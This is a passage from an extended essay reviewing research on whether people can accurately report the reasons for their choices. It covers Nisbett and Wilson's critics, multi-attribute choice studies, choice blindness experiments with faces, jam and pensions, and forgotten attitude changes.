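The observers did as well as the readers on intelligence, where their guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects, and about as badly on everything else. Nisbett and Wilson thought the two groups' answers were too similar to have come from different methods, and concluded that both groups had relied on the same causal theories.

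The result for intelligence is little evidence about introspection, because no reader could have improved much on 0.98. The other three judgements are a better test, since a reader with any insight into her own liking had plenty of room to do better than an observer. But each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each fact, so a single fact with an unusual effect can change it a great deal. The correlation of 0.11 is therefore weak evidence that the readers knew nothing.

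*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that using agreement between subjects and observers as evidence confounds the test. It adds that Nisbett and Wilson's data could reflect demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest what answer the experimenter expects. If people who have only heard a description of the experiment give the same answers as those who took part, perhaps both groups were saying what the question seemed to call for. The participants might then have had a better answer and not given it.

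### What the averages hid

In *Limits on perception of cognitive processes* (1978), Smith and Miller criticized both Nisbett and Wilson's theory and their statistics. They argued that the theory could not be falsified, because Nisbett and Wilson could say that a subject whose report was false had misapplied a causal theory, and that a subject whose report was true had a causal theory that happened to be right. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that they defined causality in a way that made it inaccessible to subjects.

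The charge of unfalsifiability is only partly fair. Reports more accurate than observers' guesses would count against the theory, and Nisbett and Bellows predicted which judgement the readers would get right. In a master's thesis reviewing the dispute, *In Search of Introspection*, MacCoun (1983) concludes that the problem isn't fatal as long as researchers decide in advance what would count as a plausible cause.

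Smith and Miller's statistical objection was more damaging. They obtained the data from the job-applicant experiment and compared each reader's reports with her own ratings, whereas Nisbett and Bellows had compared group averages. According to MacCoun, they found small but significant correlations: readers who said a fact had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings. Smith and Miller took this as clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes.

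Averages can hide this kind of knowledge. Suppose three women each rate the applicant twice, once without the spilled coffee and once with it, and forget the first reading before the second. Ann finds the accident endearing, Beth doesn't care, and Carol thinks it careless. Each reports exactly how the coffee affected her liking for the applicant, while an observer guesses that it makes no difference to anyone.

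| | True shift in liking | Own report | Observer's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Beth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the average report and the average guess both match the average effect, so an experimenter who looked only at averages would find no sign that the women knew more than the observer. But the women were right in all three cases, while the observer was wrong about Ann and Carol by two points each. Averages can also make people look more accurate than they are. If Ann had reported Carol's shift and Carol had reported Ann's, each would have been wrong by four points, but the bottom row would be the same.

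Averaging may also have made the readers and observers in the real experiment look more alike than they were. When an experimenter averages many reports, a causal theory that everyone shares remains, but whatever is peculiar to one reader tends to cancel out. The correlations of 0.77 to 0.99 therefore measure how closely the typical report resembled the typical guess, not how closely any one woman's report resembled any one observer's guess.

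Smith and Miller's own method has a weakness too. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so nobody can calculate how much the coffee changed her rating. If she liked the applicant more than average, the coffee may have been the reason, or she may be someone who likes most people. She could also have noticed that her rating was high and concluded that the coffee must have helped. That would be self-interpretation, and it would produce the same correlation.

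### Many judgements from each person

The obvious remedy is to have each person judge many cases, so that an experimenter can work out what influenced that person in particular. The psychologist Peter White did this in 1980, in an experiment that MacCoun describes. White's subjects read descriptions of 32 fictitious people, each with a different combination of traits, and rated how much they liked them. White calculated how much each trait had actually affected each subject's ratings, and correlated the results with what that subject reported.

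White compared subjects who reported on the traits immediately with subjects who reported a week after making their judgements, rather than with observers. He assumed that after a week the subjects would have forgotten how they had judged and would have to rely on general theories. The subjects who reported immediately were significantly more accurate on three of five traits. When White pooled the subjects, as Nisbett and Bellows had done, the difference disappeared.

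Other studies gave this result little support. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reported a reanalysis of White's data and a new experiment with 51 undergraduates, and neither gave evidence that memory of the process made people's reports more accurate. MacCoun had also asked participants to evaluate 32 fictitious people, telling some participants to think aloud and others to attend carefully. Their reports were more accurate than chance, but neither the instructions nor a week's delay made a significant difference.

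A 1981 study by Wright and Rip compared people with observers who knew them well. They asked 140 high-school students and their parents to rank 32 hypothetical colleges that differed in five ways. Each family member then said how desirable they found each feature and estimated the other two's answers. People described their own preferences significantly more accurately than their relatives did. The relatives had known them for years and had just done the same task, so they were much better placed to judge than strangers given a one-line description. Still, a student could remember her own rankings, which her mother may not have seen.

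In a second experiment, Wright and Rip led some people to rely heavily on features they would normally have ignored. These people described their judgements less accurately than people who had relied on the features people are supposed to care about. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts this, because a causal theory would not include the unusual features. But people told to recall their judgements accurately still did better than observers.

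All such designs face a methodological objection. A person who judges dozens of cases can notice a pattern in her own answers and may report it without any introspection. In a book published in 1980, Nisbett and Lee Ross added that people in everyday life meet one warm instructor or one cold one, never two who differ only in warmth. MacCoun replies that hardly any experiment would qualify if researchers had to hold everything else constant in the way Nisbett and Ross demand.

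Repeated measurement doesn't always show that subjects know their own reasons better than observers do. Weiss and Brown asked women to record their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, the women's opinions about what had influenced their moods differed greatly from the influences that Weiss and Brown estimated from the diaries. A group of observers gave almost the same opinions as the women. A diary records what accompanied a mood, which may not be what caused it, but Wilson and two colleagues got similar results in 1982 when they asked only what predicted people's moods.

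MacCoun found no obvious reason why the mood studies should disagree with the college study. One possible reason is that students rank colleges by considering their features, whereas people don't choose their moods by considering the weather. A student who gives great weight to a college's cost has probably thought about cost and can remember doing so, but a woman whose mood drops on Mondays may never have thought about the day.

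By the late 1980s, this line of research had largely stopped. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) attribute this to the many factors that can affect reports when researchers compare subjects with observers. They cite several studies, including one by Kraut and Lewis (1982), that show how hard these factors are to separate. White concluded in 1987 that tests based on these comparisons had been inconclusive and that refining them further would probably be pointless. Johansson and colleagues add that researchers couldn't compare suspected confabulations with genuine introspective reports, because nobody could say what a genuine report should look like.

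### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, re-examined the question with larger samples and better statistical models. They think earlier researchers probably mismeasured people's awareness because they assumed that everyone chooses by weighing all the features of each option. Many people use shortcuts instead, so a researcher must find out whether someone used one before judging whether she knows how she chose.

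They ran five studies with 1,144 Americans, after excluding people who had not paid enough attention. In two of the studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent, which were described in a table by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In one of these studies everyone saw the same pairs, and in the other each person saw newly generated pairs. In a third study, participants chose between real films, which differed in things like plot and cinematography, and later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. For the other two studies, they recruited observers for the first home study and for the film study.

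Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones that had mattered to them, and picked the one that had mattered most. They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts and said how well each matched what they had done.

To check these answers, Morris and colleagues fitted models to each person's choices. The fullest model assigns every attribute a weight between −1 and 1, with negative weights for things the person dislikes. It scales each attribute from 0 to 1 and adds up the results:

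value of a home = (weight 1 × attribute 1) + (weight 2 × attribute 2) + … + (weight 9 × attribute 9)

Suppose homes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, so a home of 2,000 square feet scores 0.5 for size and a home of 1,600 scores 0.3. The larger home has a poor kitchen, which scores 0.2, and the smaller one has an excellent kitchen, which scores 0.9. If someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else, the larger home is worth 0.415 to her and the smaller one 0.405, so she should slightly prefer the larger.

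The shortcuts simplify this sum. A person may choose by a single attribute. If she looks only at size, for example, she will take the larger home. She may instead give equal weight to all the attributes she cares about. The larger home is then worth 0.7 and the smaller 1.2, so she will take the smaller. Or she may note which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Some of the shortcuts can be combined, which makes six possible methods including the full weighing. Because the methods sometimes lead to different choices, a long series of choices can reveal which method a person is using.

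People don't always choose the option they value more, especially when the two are close. The models allow for this with a standard formula for the probability of choosing home A over home B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

β measures how consistently a person follows her own values. If β is 4, she will choose a home that leads by 0.5 about 88% of the time, but one that leads by 0.01 only about 51% of the time. For each participant, the researchers estimated β and the nine weights under every method, then calculated how probable each method was given her choices. The calculation penalises flexible methods, since a model with nine adjustable weights can fit almost anything. When the researchers tested the procedure on simulated people, it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

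Morris and colleagues scored each participant by correlating her nine reported weights with the nine weights that the models estimated from her choices. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the home studies and 0.57 in the film study. About half of the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, and they could score almost perfectly by naming it. Without these participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants could also report more than which attributes they had ignored. For each person's three heaviest weights alone, the correlations averaged 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

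People knew less about their method than about their weights. In the home studies, 35% and 36% described all three shortcuts correctly, as did 47% in the film study. Someone guessing at random among the six methods would be right about 17% of the time. Only 40% of participants had used the full weighing that earlier researchers attributed to everyone.

Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured reliably predicted accuracy, including how introspective people considered themselves on questionnaires.

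### Deciders and observers

These scores alone could reflect good guesswork. Most renters probably prefer a good kitchen to a bad one, so a participant could score fairly well by describing the average renter. Morris and colleagues therefore paired each observer with an original participant (the decider). The observer saw all 100 pairs of options, learned after each pair which option the decider had chosen, and had to press the same button. The observer then answered the questions about the decider's weights and shortcuts, and received a bonus for accuracy, which the decider had not.

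This is a harder test than Nisbett and Wilson had asked for, because these observers had the decider's whole record of choices, while theirs had only a general description. The deciders still did better. Their reported weights had a higher correlation with the fitted weights than the observers' guesses did, by 0.17 in the home study and 0.25 in the film study. Subtracting these differences from the deciders' average correlations gives observer averages of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films.

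The deciders were also 24 to 35% more likely than the observers to name the right method. Only a minority of either group did so in any study, so the lead was roughly 7 to 12 percentage points. The evidence for this advantage is weaker than that for weights. In the film study, the difference was not statistically significant on one measure of how well the reported method fitted the choices.

If the deciders had only inferred their preferences from their choices, the observers should have been about as accurate. The deciders might have had other private evidence, such as memories of earlier house-hunting or ideas about what sort of people they were. Morris and colleagues think such evidence is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their deciders demographically did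 no better than those who didn't. But the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out every explanation of this kind.

One such explanation, that deciders inferred their weights from their own reactions, is especially hard to rule out. While reading a table, a decider may have felt put off by heavy traffic, or heard herself think "not with that kitchen", and later worked out her weights from this, much as Katherine worked out that she wanted a second child. No observer had this evidence, so the result is compatible with both self-interpretation and direct introspection. It is much less compatible with the claim that people explain their choices using only theories that any outsider could apply.

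Morris and colleagues described the home task to 147 decision scientists who had not heard of it and asked them to predict how well people would do. On average, the experts expected a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights, about half the true figure. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average prediction of 0.32. However, the experts predicted almost exactly how many people would describe their method correctly.

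### Parents choosing a school

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, used a similar approach but reached a much less favorable conclusion about people's self-knowledge. They were interested in school-choice policies, which assume that parents know what matters to them. In the first of their four studies, 191 people recruited online imagined choosing a high school for their children. They made 14 choices, each among three schools that differed on seven attributes, including graduation rate, average test score and other parents' ratings. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute.

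The researchers estimated how much each person valued every level of an attribute, and used the difference in value between the best and worst levels to measure the attribute's importance. If moving from the worst graduation rate to the best added 3 units of value, and the figures for all seven attributes totaled 10, the graduation rate had a weight of 30%. The correlation between these weights and the ones people stated averaged 0.52, and ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 across attributes.

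Even with perfect self-knowledge, a person's stated weights would not correlate perfectly with the weights estimated from their choices, because 14 choices allow only a rough estimate. Cash and Oppenheimer therefore simulated people who chose exactly as their stated weights implied, and the correlation averaged 0.79. Real participants fell well short of this, with average correlations between 0.34 and 0.54 across the four studies. Being a parent made no important difference, and neither did using less academic attributes or giving people an overall grade for each school. People's stated weights implied a different choice from their estimated weights in about 16 to 21% of decisions.

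These correlations are much lower than those for rented homes, but they measure different things. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person could rank nine attributes by how much weight she gave them. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and tested whether the people who claimed to give it more weight really did. Suppose everyone cares greatly about graduation rates and hardly at all about other parents' ratings. A participant who said so would do well on Morris and colleagues' measure even if she had no idea how she differed from anyone else, but saying so would not improve her result on Cash and Oppenheimer's.

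The simulated ceiling may also be somewhat too high. The simulated people made no errors and all weighed every attribute in the same additive way, whereas real people are inconsistent and often use shortcuts. Both would lower the correlation even for someone who knew exactly what she cared about. Even so, the study shows that people can have a fair idea of their priorities and still misstate them by enough to matter, for example when they tell a school board what to improve.

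Cash and Oppenheimer's study doesn't show whether people know their priorities better than observers do, because it mainly compared people's statements with their own choices. The correlation of 0.52 between the two could be far better than a friend would achieve, or no better. The study's results limit how accurate we should take people to be, while the results for deciders and observers concern how much of that accuracy comes from knowledge that observers lack.

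### Listed attributes and unnoticed influences

Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions about whether people know why they choose are compatible with those of Morris and colleagues, because their experiments tested knowledge of different influences. The renters saw nine attributes, any of which they could treat as a reason for taking a home, and they knew to attend to how they were choosing. Nobody presented position to the stocking shoppers as a feature to consider, and few of them would have thought that being furthest to the right was a good reason to call a stocking the best.

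A renter could have been wrong about the influence of position and still have scored perfectly. Morris and colleagues randomised which home appeared on which side, and their models had no weight for position, so a slight lean towards the home on the right would have counted as noise. They also excluded anyone who had chosen the same side on more than 80% of trials. This sensibly guards against people who click without reading, but it would also have removed a renter who behaved like the most extreme of the stocking shoppers.

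The renters may also have been reporting their own plans, and Nisbett and Wilson never denied that people know their plans. A person who faces 100 similar tables may decide early on to take the larger home unless the traffic is terrible. That plan guides her choices, and she can report it. Nisbett and Wilson would have been more surprised if she could also report an influence that was not part of her plan.

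The renters were mostly reporting their motivating reasons, in the sense used for the voter and her bill, and how much each reason had counted. The shoppers missed a cause that was not one of their reasons, like the page order of the voter's leaflet.

The job-applicant experiment doesn't fit this division neatly. The coffee and the credentials were both in the file, and the readers could have treated either as a reason. Yet their average reports about liking, sympathy and flexibility were no better than guesswork. One explanation is that people don't usually add up considerations to decide whether they like someone, so a fact can affect their liking without serving as a reason for it. Another is that the readers knew more than five pairs of averages could show. The published results don't settle which explanation is right.

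Morris and colleagues propose an experiment using subtle visual cues, which other researchers have shown can alter how people weigh attributes in ways that would be hard to predict beforehand. If people who see such a cue can accurately report how their weights changed, neither a causal theory nor a remembered plan would easily explain their accuracy. If they report their weights correctly but miss the effect of the cue, the same people would be succeeding as the renters did and making the shoppers' mistake.

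## Choice blindness: defending a face or a jam one did not choose

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had chosen the stockings they praised, but people can also defend choices they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, cognitive scientists at Lund University in Sweden, and their colleagues took a magician's advice on how to hand people the opposite of what they had picked, then asked them to explain the choice. Most people didn't notice the switch, and many explained why they had preferred what they were handed. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness.

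The stocking study could not show which shoppers were wrong, but this method can identify individual false reports. If a man picks a photo of a woman without earrings and then says he picked her for her earrings, his explanation is false.

### Swapping the faces

The experimenter showed 15 pairs of greyscale photographs of women's faces to each of 120 participants, who pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid what appeared to be the chosen one across the table. Participants had to explain six of their choices while looking at the photograph. In three of those six (the 7th, 10th and 14th pairs), the photograph showed the woman they had not chosen.

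To perform the trick, the experimenter hid a second card with the opposite face behind each visible photograph. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, the visible photographs had black backs and the hidden ones had red backs. When the experimenter pushed a red-backed card forward, the black-backed one stayed behind, almost invisible against a black tabletop, until he could sweep it into his lap. The participant lost sight of the faces for about two seconds.

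Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. The researchers also varied how alike the faces were. Independent raters gave one set of pairs an average similarity of 5.7 and the other 3.4, on a scale from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar). Two participants discovered the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. Excluding them left 354 swapped trials.

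Participants noticed 46 of the swaps (13%) at the time, counting any sign that they thought something had gone wrong. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped photographs. They credited correct picks even if the person also picked unswapped photographs. Even so, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps in total. People who caught one swap also became suspicious and looked out for others. With the trials after each person's first detection left out, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, give a total of 20.4%.

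Participants with unlimited time noticed 36% of the swaps, and those with two or five seconds noticed about 20%. The similarity of the two faces did not affect how often people noticed, which suggests that they weren't simply mistaking one woman for the other. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice such a swap if someone tried it in an experiment.

The researchers had already tried the idea on a computer, swapping the two options while the participant moved the cursor. People noticed 19% of the swaps when choosing between abstract patterns, 32% with women's faces and 37% with men's. In the version with men's faces, an eye tracker confirmed that participants looked at the pictures both before choosing and while explaining their choice.

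### What people said about the face in their hand

Johansson and colleagues found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between people's explanations of choices they had made and choices they had not. Independent raters, who did not know which faces the experimenter had swapped, scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on each measure. The average scores were near the middle of the scale, so the similarity was not due to everyone giving flat answers. People who had missed a swap questioned their own motives more often, but in only 5% of the explanations.

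However, the explanations were so short that they left little room for differences to appear. They averaged 33 characters for unswapped faces and 38 for swapped ones, about the length of "she looked nice and had a kind smile". Johansson and colleagues ran a second experiment with 80 participants, who noticed 27.5% of the swaps. They encouraged some participants to keep talking for up to a minute, and these longer explanations averaged 97 words. The researchers counted hedges such as "perhaps", pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives and many other features.

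Of nearly fifty comparisons between explanations of swapped and unswapped faces, only two were statistically significant, both in the long explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about unswapped faces and 7.8% of the words about swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7% respectively. With so many comparisons, about two such results would be likely by chance. But both differences are in the direction one would expect if people had slightly more to say about the face they had chosen and liked it slightly more.

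The researchers compared people's explanations with the two photographs and found that some mentioned a feature only the unchosen face had. One man said, "I like [her] earrings!" although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. Earrings cannot have led him to choose her, so the reason he gave is false. His answer is strong evidence, from an individual rather than a group average, that people sometimes give sincere but false reasons.

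His answer is weaker evidence that he never knew his real reason. The experimenter has misled him about which woman he chose, and he gives a reason that would make sense of the choice he thinks he made. The shoppers knew which stockings they had chosen and were wrong only about why. His mistake about the choice is an honest one, since someone he had no cause to distrust has just handed him the photograph. Saying that he chose her for her earrings looks more like confabulation, because he cannot have remembered being drawn to earrings he was not looking at.

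Other explanations fitted only the face that the person had originally chosen. For example, a participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman said that he chose her because she smiled. His remark proves that he remembered something about the face he chose, but he may have only guessed that the smile was what attracted him. Johansson and colleagues therefore go too far in calling this an unquestionable case of truthful report. Still, such remarks show that people can miss a swap without having lost all memory of the original.

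Some explanations, such as "she has a nice face", could apply to either woman. The researchers also couldn't sort explanations of unswapped choices by whether they described the chosen face or the one in the person's hand, because these were the same face.

### Jam, tea and pensions

Judging strangers' faces is an unusual task, so Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, moved the experiment to a supermarket in Lund. Posing as quality-control consultants, they asked 180 customers to compare two jams by taste and two teas by smell. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different product in each half. For one of the two comparisons, the experimenter turned both jars upside down as he put them back on the table. After naming a favourite, the customer sampled from the same jar again, this time getting the other product, and explained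 the choice.

Customers objected at once in 14.4% of the swapped jam trials and 13.8% of the tea trials. In another 6.2% of jam trials and 6.9% of tea trials, they said at the end that they had noticed. In a further 12.4% and 11.5%, they remarked that the second sample seemed different, perhaps stronger or sweeter, but didn't realise it was the other product. Counting all of these as detections, customers caught about a third of the swaps. They detected significantly more swaps with the least similar pairs (cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, and teas smelling of mango and of the aniseed drink Pernod) than with the most similar, but still fewer than half of the swaps with the least similar pairs.

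The researchers had promised half of the customers that they could take their chosen product home, expecting this to make them more careful. The promise made no difference to how often customers detected the jam swaps. For tea, customers who were promised a gift detected 19.6% of the swaps, while the others detected 46.3%. Hall and colleagues suggest that the gift may have made people less willing to complain, but they think it more likely that some of the customers without one falsely claimed to have noticed the swap.

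Perhaps some customers couldn't tell the products apart. Hall and colleagues reply that people rated the two samples as easy to distinguish, with averages of 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. People who had missed a swap gave similar ratings to those who had not had one. But these ratings measure only how well people thought they could distinguish the samples, and most of the people who missed the swapped faces were also sure that they would notice a swap. A blind test of whether each customer could tell the two jams apart would have been a better answer.

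*Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) examined pension investment, a choice with more serious consequences in real life, though its participants invested imaginary money. In each of five rounds, 98 people in Ireland read about a fictional pension company's funds, picked between three and six of them, and divided their contributions among them. They spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each portfolio. The experimenters then took the materials away and, about five seconds later, showed participants their portfolio on a screen and asked them to explain it. In the second round, the experimenters replaced one of the chosen funds with a similar one, and in the fourth, with one of very different risk.

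Of the participants, 24.5% noticed the similar replacement, which ended the experiment for them. Of those who continued, 33.8% noticed the dissimilar one. If everyone who noticed the first would also have noticed the second, the detection rate for the dissimilar replacement would be 50%. By the same reasoning, the overall detection rate is between 28.5% and 37.2%.

People were about 4 percentage points more likely to notice the switch for each extra minute they spent on a portfolio, and 8 points more likely for each question they answered correctly in a financial knowledge quiz. They were 6 points less likely to notice for each extra fund in the portfolio. This suggests that care and familiarity help. But people who already had a pension were 25 points less likely to notice, which the researchers tentatively attributed to lack of interest.

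McLaughlin and Somerville also sorted 115 explanations from people who had not noticed that their choice had been replaced. Twenty percent of the explanations conflicted with the original choice, as when a participant who had chosen a fund of American and European bonds praised the boom in Asia. Another 62% described the original choice. For example, another participant who had picked the same bond fund defended its replacement, a biotechnology fund, by saying that it invested in European government bonds. The rest were vague, irrelevant or missing.

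The 62% figure is probably somewhat too high. The researchers told the raters to be cautious about calling anything a confabulation, so some of these remarks may have fitted both funds, and the raters agreed on the category only 71% of the time. Still, many participants seem to have remembered what they wanted and failed to check whether they had got it.

### An interview before the reveal

Petitmengin and colleagues suspected that people could remember their choices much better if someone helped them. They repeated the face experiment with 30 French management and engineering students, who had unlimited time to choose. After two of the three swapped choices, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked why the student had chosen it, as in the Lund experiment. After the other, he left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes.

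The interviewer asked the student to imagine herself back at the moment of choosing, hearing the question and seeing the two faces again. He then asked what had happened next, in increasing detail. If she said that she had started with the eyes, he might ask whether she was looking only at them or also at the rest of the face. He never asked why she had made her choice, because that question tends to elicit justifications and general theories. At the end of the interview, she turned the photograph over.

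With the interview, students detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% without it. The difference is smaller if one counts only the students who objected on seeing the photograph:

| | Ordinary question | Guided interview |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed on seeing the swapped photograph | 5 | 8 |
| Identified it readily at the end | 4 | 9 |
| Identified it with more help or less certainty | 7 | 3 |
| Never noticed | 32 | 5 |
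| Total trials | 48 | 25 |

Even after spending half an hour recalling the faces, only about a third of the students objected when they saw the wrong one. Most of the others identified it in the final questioning, some only after the experimenter had explained the trick. By then the interview itself may have been a clue, since a student who learned that some photographs had been swapped might well suspect the one she had spent half an hour discussing. Petitmengin and colleagues give "This was when you asked me a lot of questions" as an example of how students pointed out a swapped photograph.

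The interviewer also knew which photographs he had swapped. The researchers argue that he could not have biased the students because he never suggested what the faces looked like, as anyone could check in the transcripts. But a transcript would not record an encouraging look as a student turned over the card. The study also had no comparison group of students who spent just as long recalling the faces without describing how they had decided, so it doesn't show which part of the interview helped. The researchers attribute the higher detection rate to the repeated prompts to remember the pictures.

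Petitmengin and colleagues conclude more broadly that such an interview can give people access to their decision processes. Students did describe these processes in much more detail. One said that she kept the first face in mind and laid it over the second like a tracing. But catching a swap requires remembering which face one chose, and a student could remember that perfectly while being wrong about how or why she chose it. The researchers suggest testing such descriptions against recordings of eye movements, for example by checking whether a student who says she began with the left-hand photograph really did. Without such a check, the detection rate is evidence of how well the students remember faces, but provides little evidence of how well they know their reasons.

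### Why people miss the swap

Forgetting and poor attention, the simplest explanations, don't account for every case. Poor attention at the start probably plays some part, since people notice more swaps when they have longer to look. Forgetting cannot explain the participants who described their original pension fund while defending its replacement. It also doesn't fit the French students well, most of whom could still identify the wrong face after at least 17 minutes, by which time their memory should have been weaker.

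Seeing the wrong item might instead overwrite the memory of the right one. Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), describes a surprise memory test at the end of an early computer experiment. When participants saw the pairs again, they tended to remember the swapped item as the one they had originally preferred. Overwriting would produce this result, but so would a weak memory that people filled in from later events. The French students' interview would have protected them against overwriting, because they rehearsed the original face before they saw its replacement.

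People may also remember something of what they chose but not compare it with what they receive. This explanation accounts for the most evidence, including the man who praised a smile while looking at a solemn face and the customers who noticed that the jam tasted different but didn't conclude that it was a different jam. Johansson and colleagues say they have no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps if asked to look for them. They don't commit to a mechanism, but they point out that a failure to compare is hard to reconcile with theories that the brain routinely checks the results of actions against intentions. Perhaps the brain checks less routinely than those theories suppose, at least when nothing has gone wrong before, since people who point at a photograph in ordinary life are hardly ever handed a different one.

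Trust in the experimenter could explain why people don't compare what they are given with what they chose. It could also lead them to notice the switch and say nothing out of politeness, but few seem to have done so. Once the researchers had explained the trick, participants had good reason to claim that they had seen through it, yet many showed surprise or even disbelief instead. Politeness may explain part of the tea result, if the promise of a gift made customers reluctant to complain.

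There is little direct evidence that trust stops people from checking. McLaughlin and Somerville warned half of their participants, in one sentence, that employers might cheat employees by changing their pension choices. The warning had no significant effect on detection, but they concede that it may have been too weak. In the French study, students who answered the ordinary question detected 9 of 21 swaps when the swap was the first in the series but only 2 of 12 when it was the last. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest that the students had grown more trusting or were confusing the many faces they had seen. However, the experiment stopped for anyone who objected on seeing a swapped photograph, so only students who had not objected to earlier swaps reached the last one, and this alone could have lowered the detection rate.

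People may also accept the wrong item because they hardly care which one they get. The Lund researchers had roughly matched the faces in each pair for attractiveness, so a person with a slight preference for one lost little by receiving the other. In the jam trials, customers who detected the swap had rated the two jams further apart than those who missed it. The tea trials showed no such difference. Hall and colleagues admit that anyone would notice a swap of spouses at the altar, but they reply that if participants' lack of interest discredited their study, it would also discredit almost all psychological research on decisions.

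That reply defends the method, but it doesn't show that the customers were ignorant of their preferences. A customer who says she likes the grapefruit jam may be right, even if she liked the cinnamon-apple a little more. She would make the same mistake as Kate, who sincerely says she distrusts her mother but in fact trusts her, only if she said she liked a jam she disliked. She didn't prefer the grapefruit when she chose, but accepting the wrong jar may have changed her preference by the time she says she does. Researchers have since tested this possibility, and have also run swaps with moral and political opinions.

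Johansson draws a more radical lesson in his thesis. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he treats beliefs and desires as tools for predicting ourselves and other people, not as entities in the brain. Choice blindness is compatible with this view but gives little reason to adopt it. People can have ordinary preferences stored in the brain and still miss the swap if they fail to compare what they wanted with what they got.

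### Whether ordinary explanations are suspect

Explanations of swapped and unswapped choices were so alike that Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people make up both. Confabulation could be "the norm and truthful reporting something that needs to be argued for", on what they call a radical reading. If people can explain a choice they never made as fluently as one they did make, perhaps they don't consult a memory of choosing in either case.

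The resemblance between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices doesn't establish that people invent their reasons for the unswapped ones. A sincere mistake can sound as emotional, detailed and certain as a memory. Two witnesses may describe a car with the same confidence and detail, although one remembers it and the other has confused it with a car she saw later. Some people explaining a swapped choice described what they had originally chosen, so not everything they said was made up. Johansson and colleagues' 2006 comparison also left out the swaps that people detected, while its unswapped choices included some where people would have noticed a swap. Even if every explanation of a missed swap were invented, it wouldn't follow that people who would have noticed a swap were inventing theirs.

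These experiments show that people can give a confident, detailed explanation of a choice without remembering their reason for it. Confidence and detail are therefore not grounds for believing the explanations people give when the photographs have not been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues suspect that people answering the ordinary question simply describe the photograph in front of them. If so, the unswapped explanations would usually fit the chosen face, but only because that face was in view. A participant who said "I liked her eyes" might be right, but neither she nor the experimenter could tell from her answer alone.

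To check whether a participant's explanation was accurate, a researcher would need independent evidence of what influenced her choice. Morris and colleagues got this evidence from the hundred choices that each of their renters made. The three short explanations that each participant in Lund gave for unswapped choices don't provide it.

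## Moral and political opinions reversed without notice

Someone who defends the wrong photograph is mistaken about which photograph she chose, but she may still know what kind of face she likes. A reversed opinion is harder to explain as a mistake about an object. A woman who reads out a statement about government surveillance and says she agrees with it is reporting an attitude, and if she said the opposite a few minutes ago, either one of her reports was false or her attitude has changed.

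### Changes of mind that people forget

By the early 1970s, psychologists had evidence that people can change their opinions without realising it. Bem and McConnell (1970) had students write essays against their own view. The students' attitudes shifted towards what they had written, yet they recalled having held the new view all along.

George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) found the same after a group discussion. As the blog post *Our Secret Attitude Changes* recounts, they asked high-school students for their opinions on social issues, including busing children to school to promote racial integration. A couple of weeks later they invited the students back to discuss busing, with supporters in one group and opponents in another. Each group also included someone the experimenters had given arguments for the other side. The students moved towards that person's view, and then remembered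 their original opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been. They did so even though they knew the experimenters had kept their first answers and would check.

These students were wrong about their past attitudes. A student who says "I've always been against busing" may still be reporting today's attitude correctly. So the experiments don't by themselves show anyone misreporting a current attitude, although Carruthers uses the essay evidence to argue that people know their own minds only by interpreting them.

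Whether they help that case depends partly on why the attitudes changed. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, a student who argues against her own view feels uncomfortable about the conflict and reduces the discomfort by changing her view. According to Bem's self-perception theory, she infers her view from what she has written, as a reader might, but only if her internal evidence is weak or ambiguous. Greenwald (1975) describes how the two theories make opposite predictions about people who have just been thinking about their original opinion. Such people should change their views more if discomfort drives the change, because the conflict is more obvious to them, and less if inference does, because they have better evidence of what they think. Greenwald considered such tests inconclusive.

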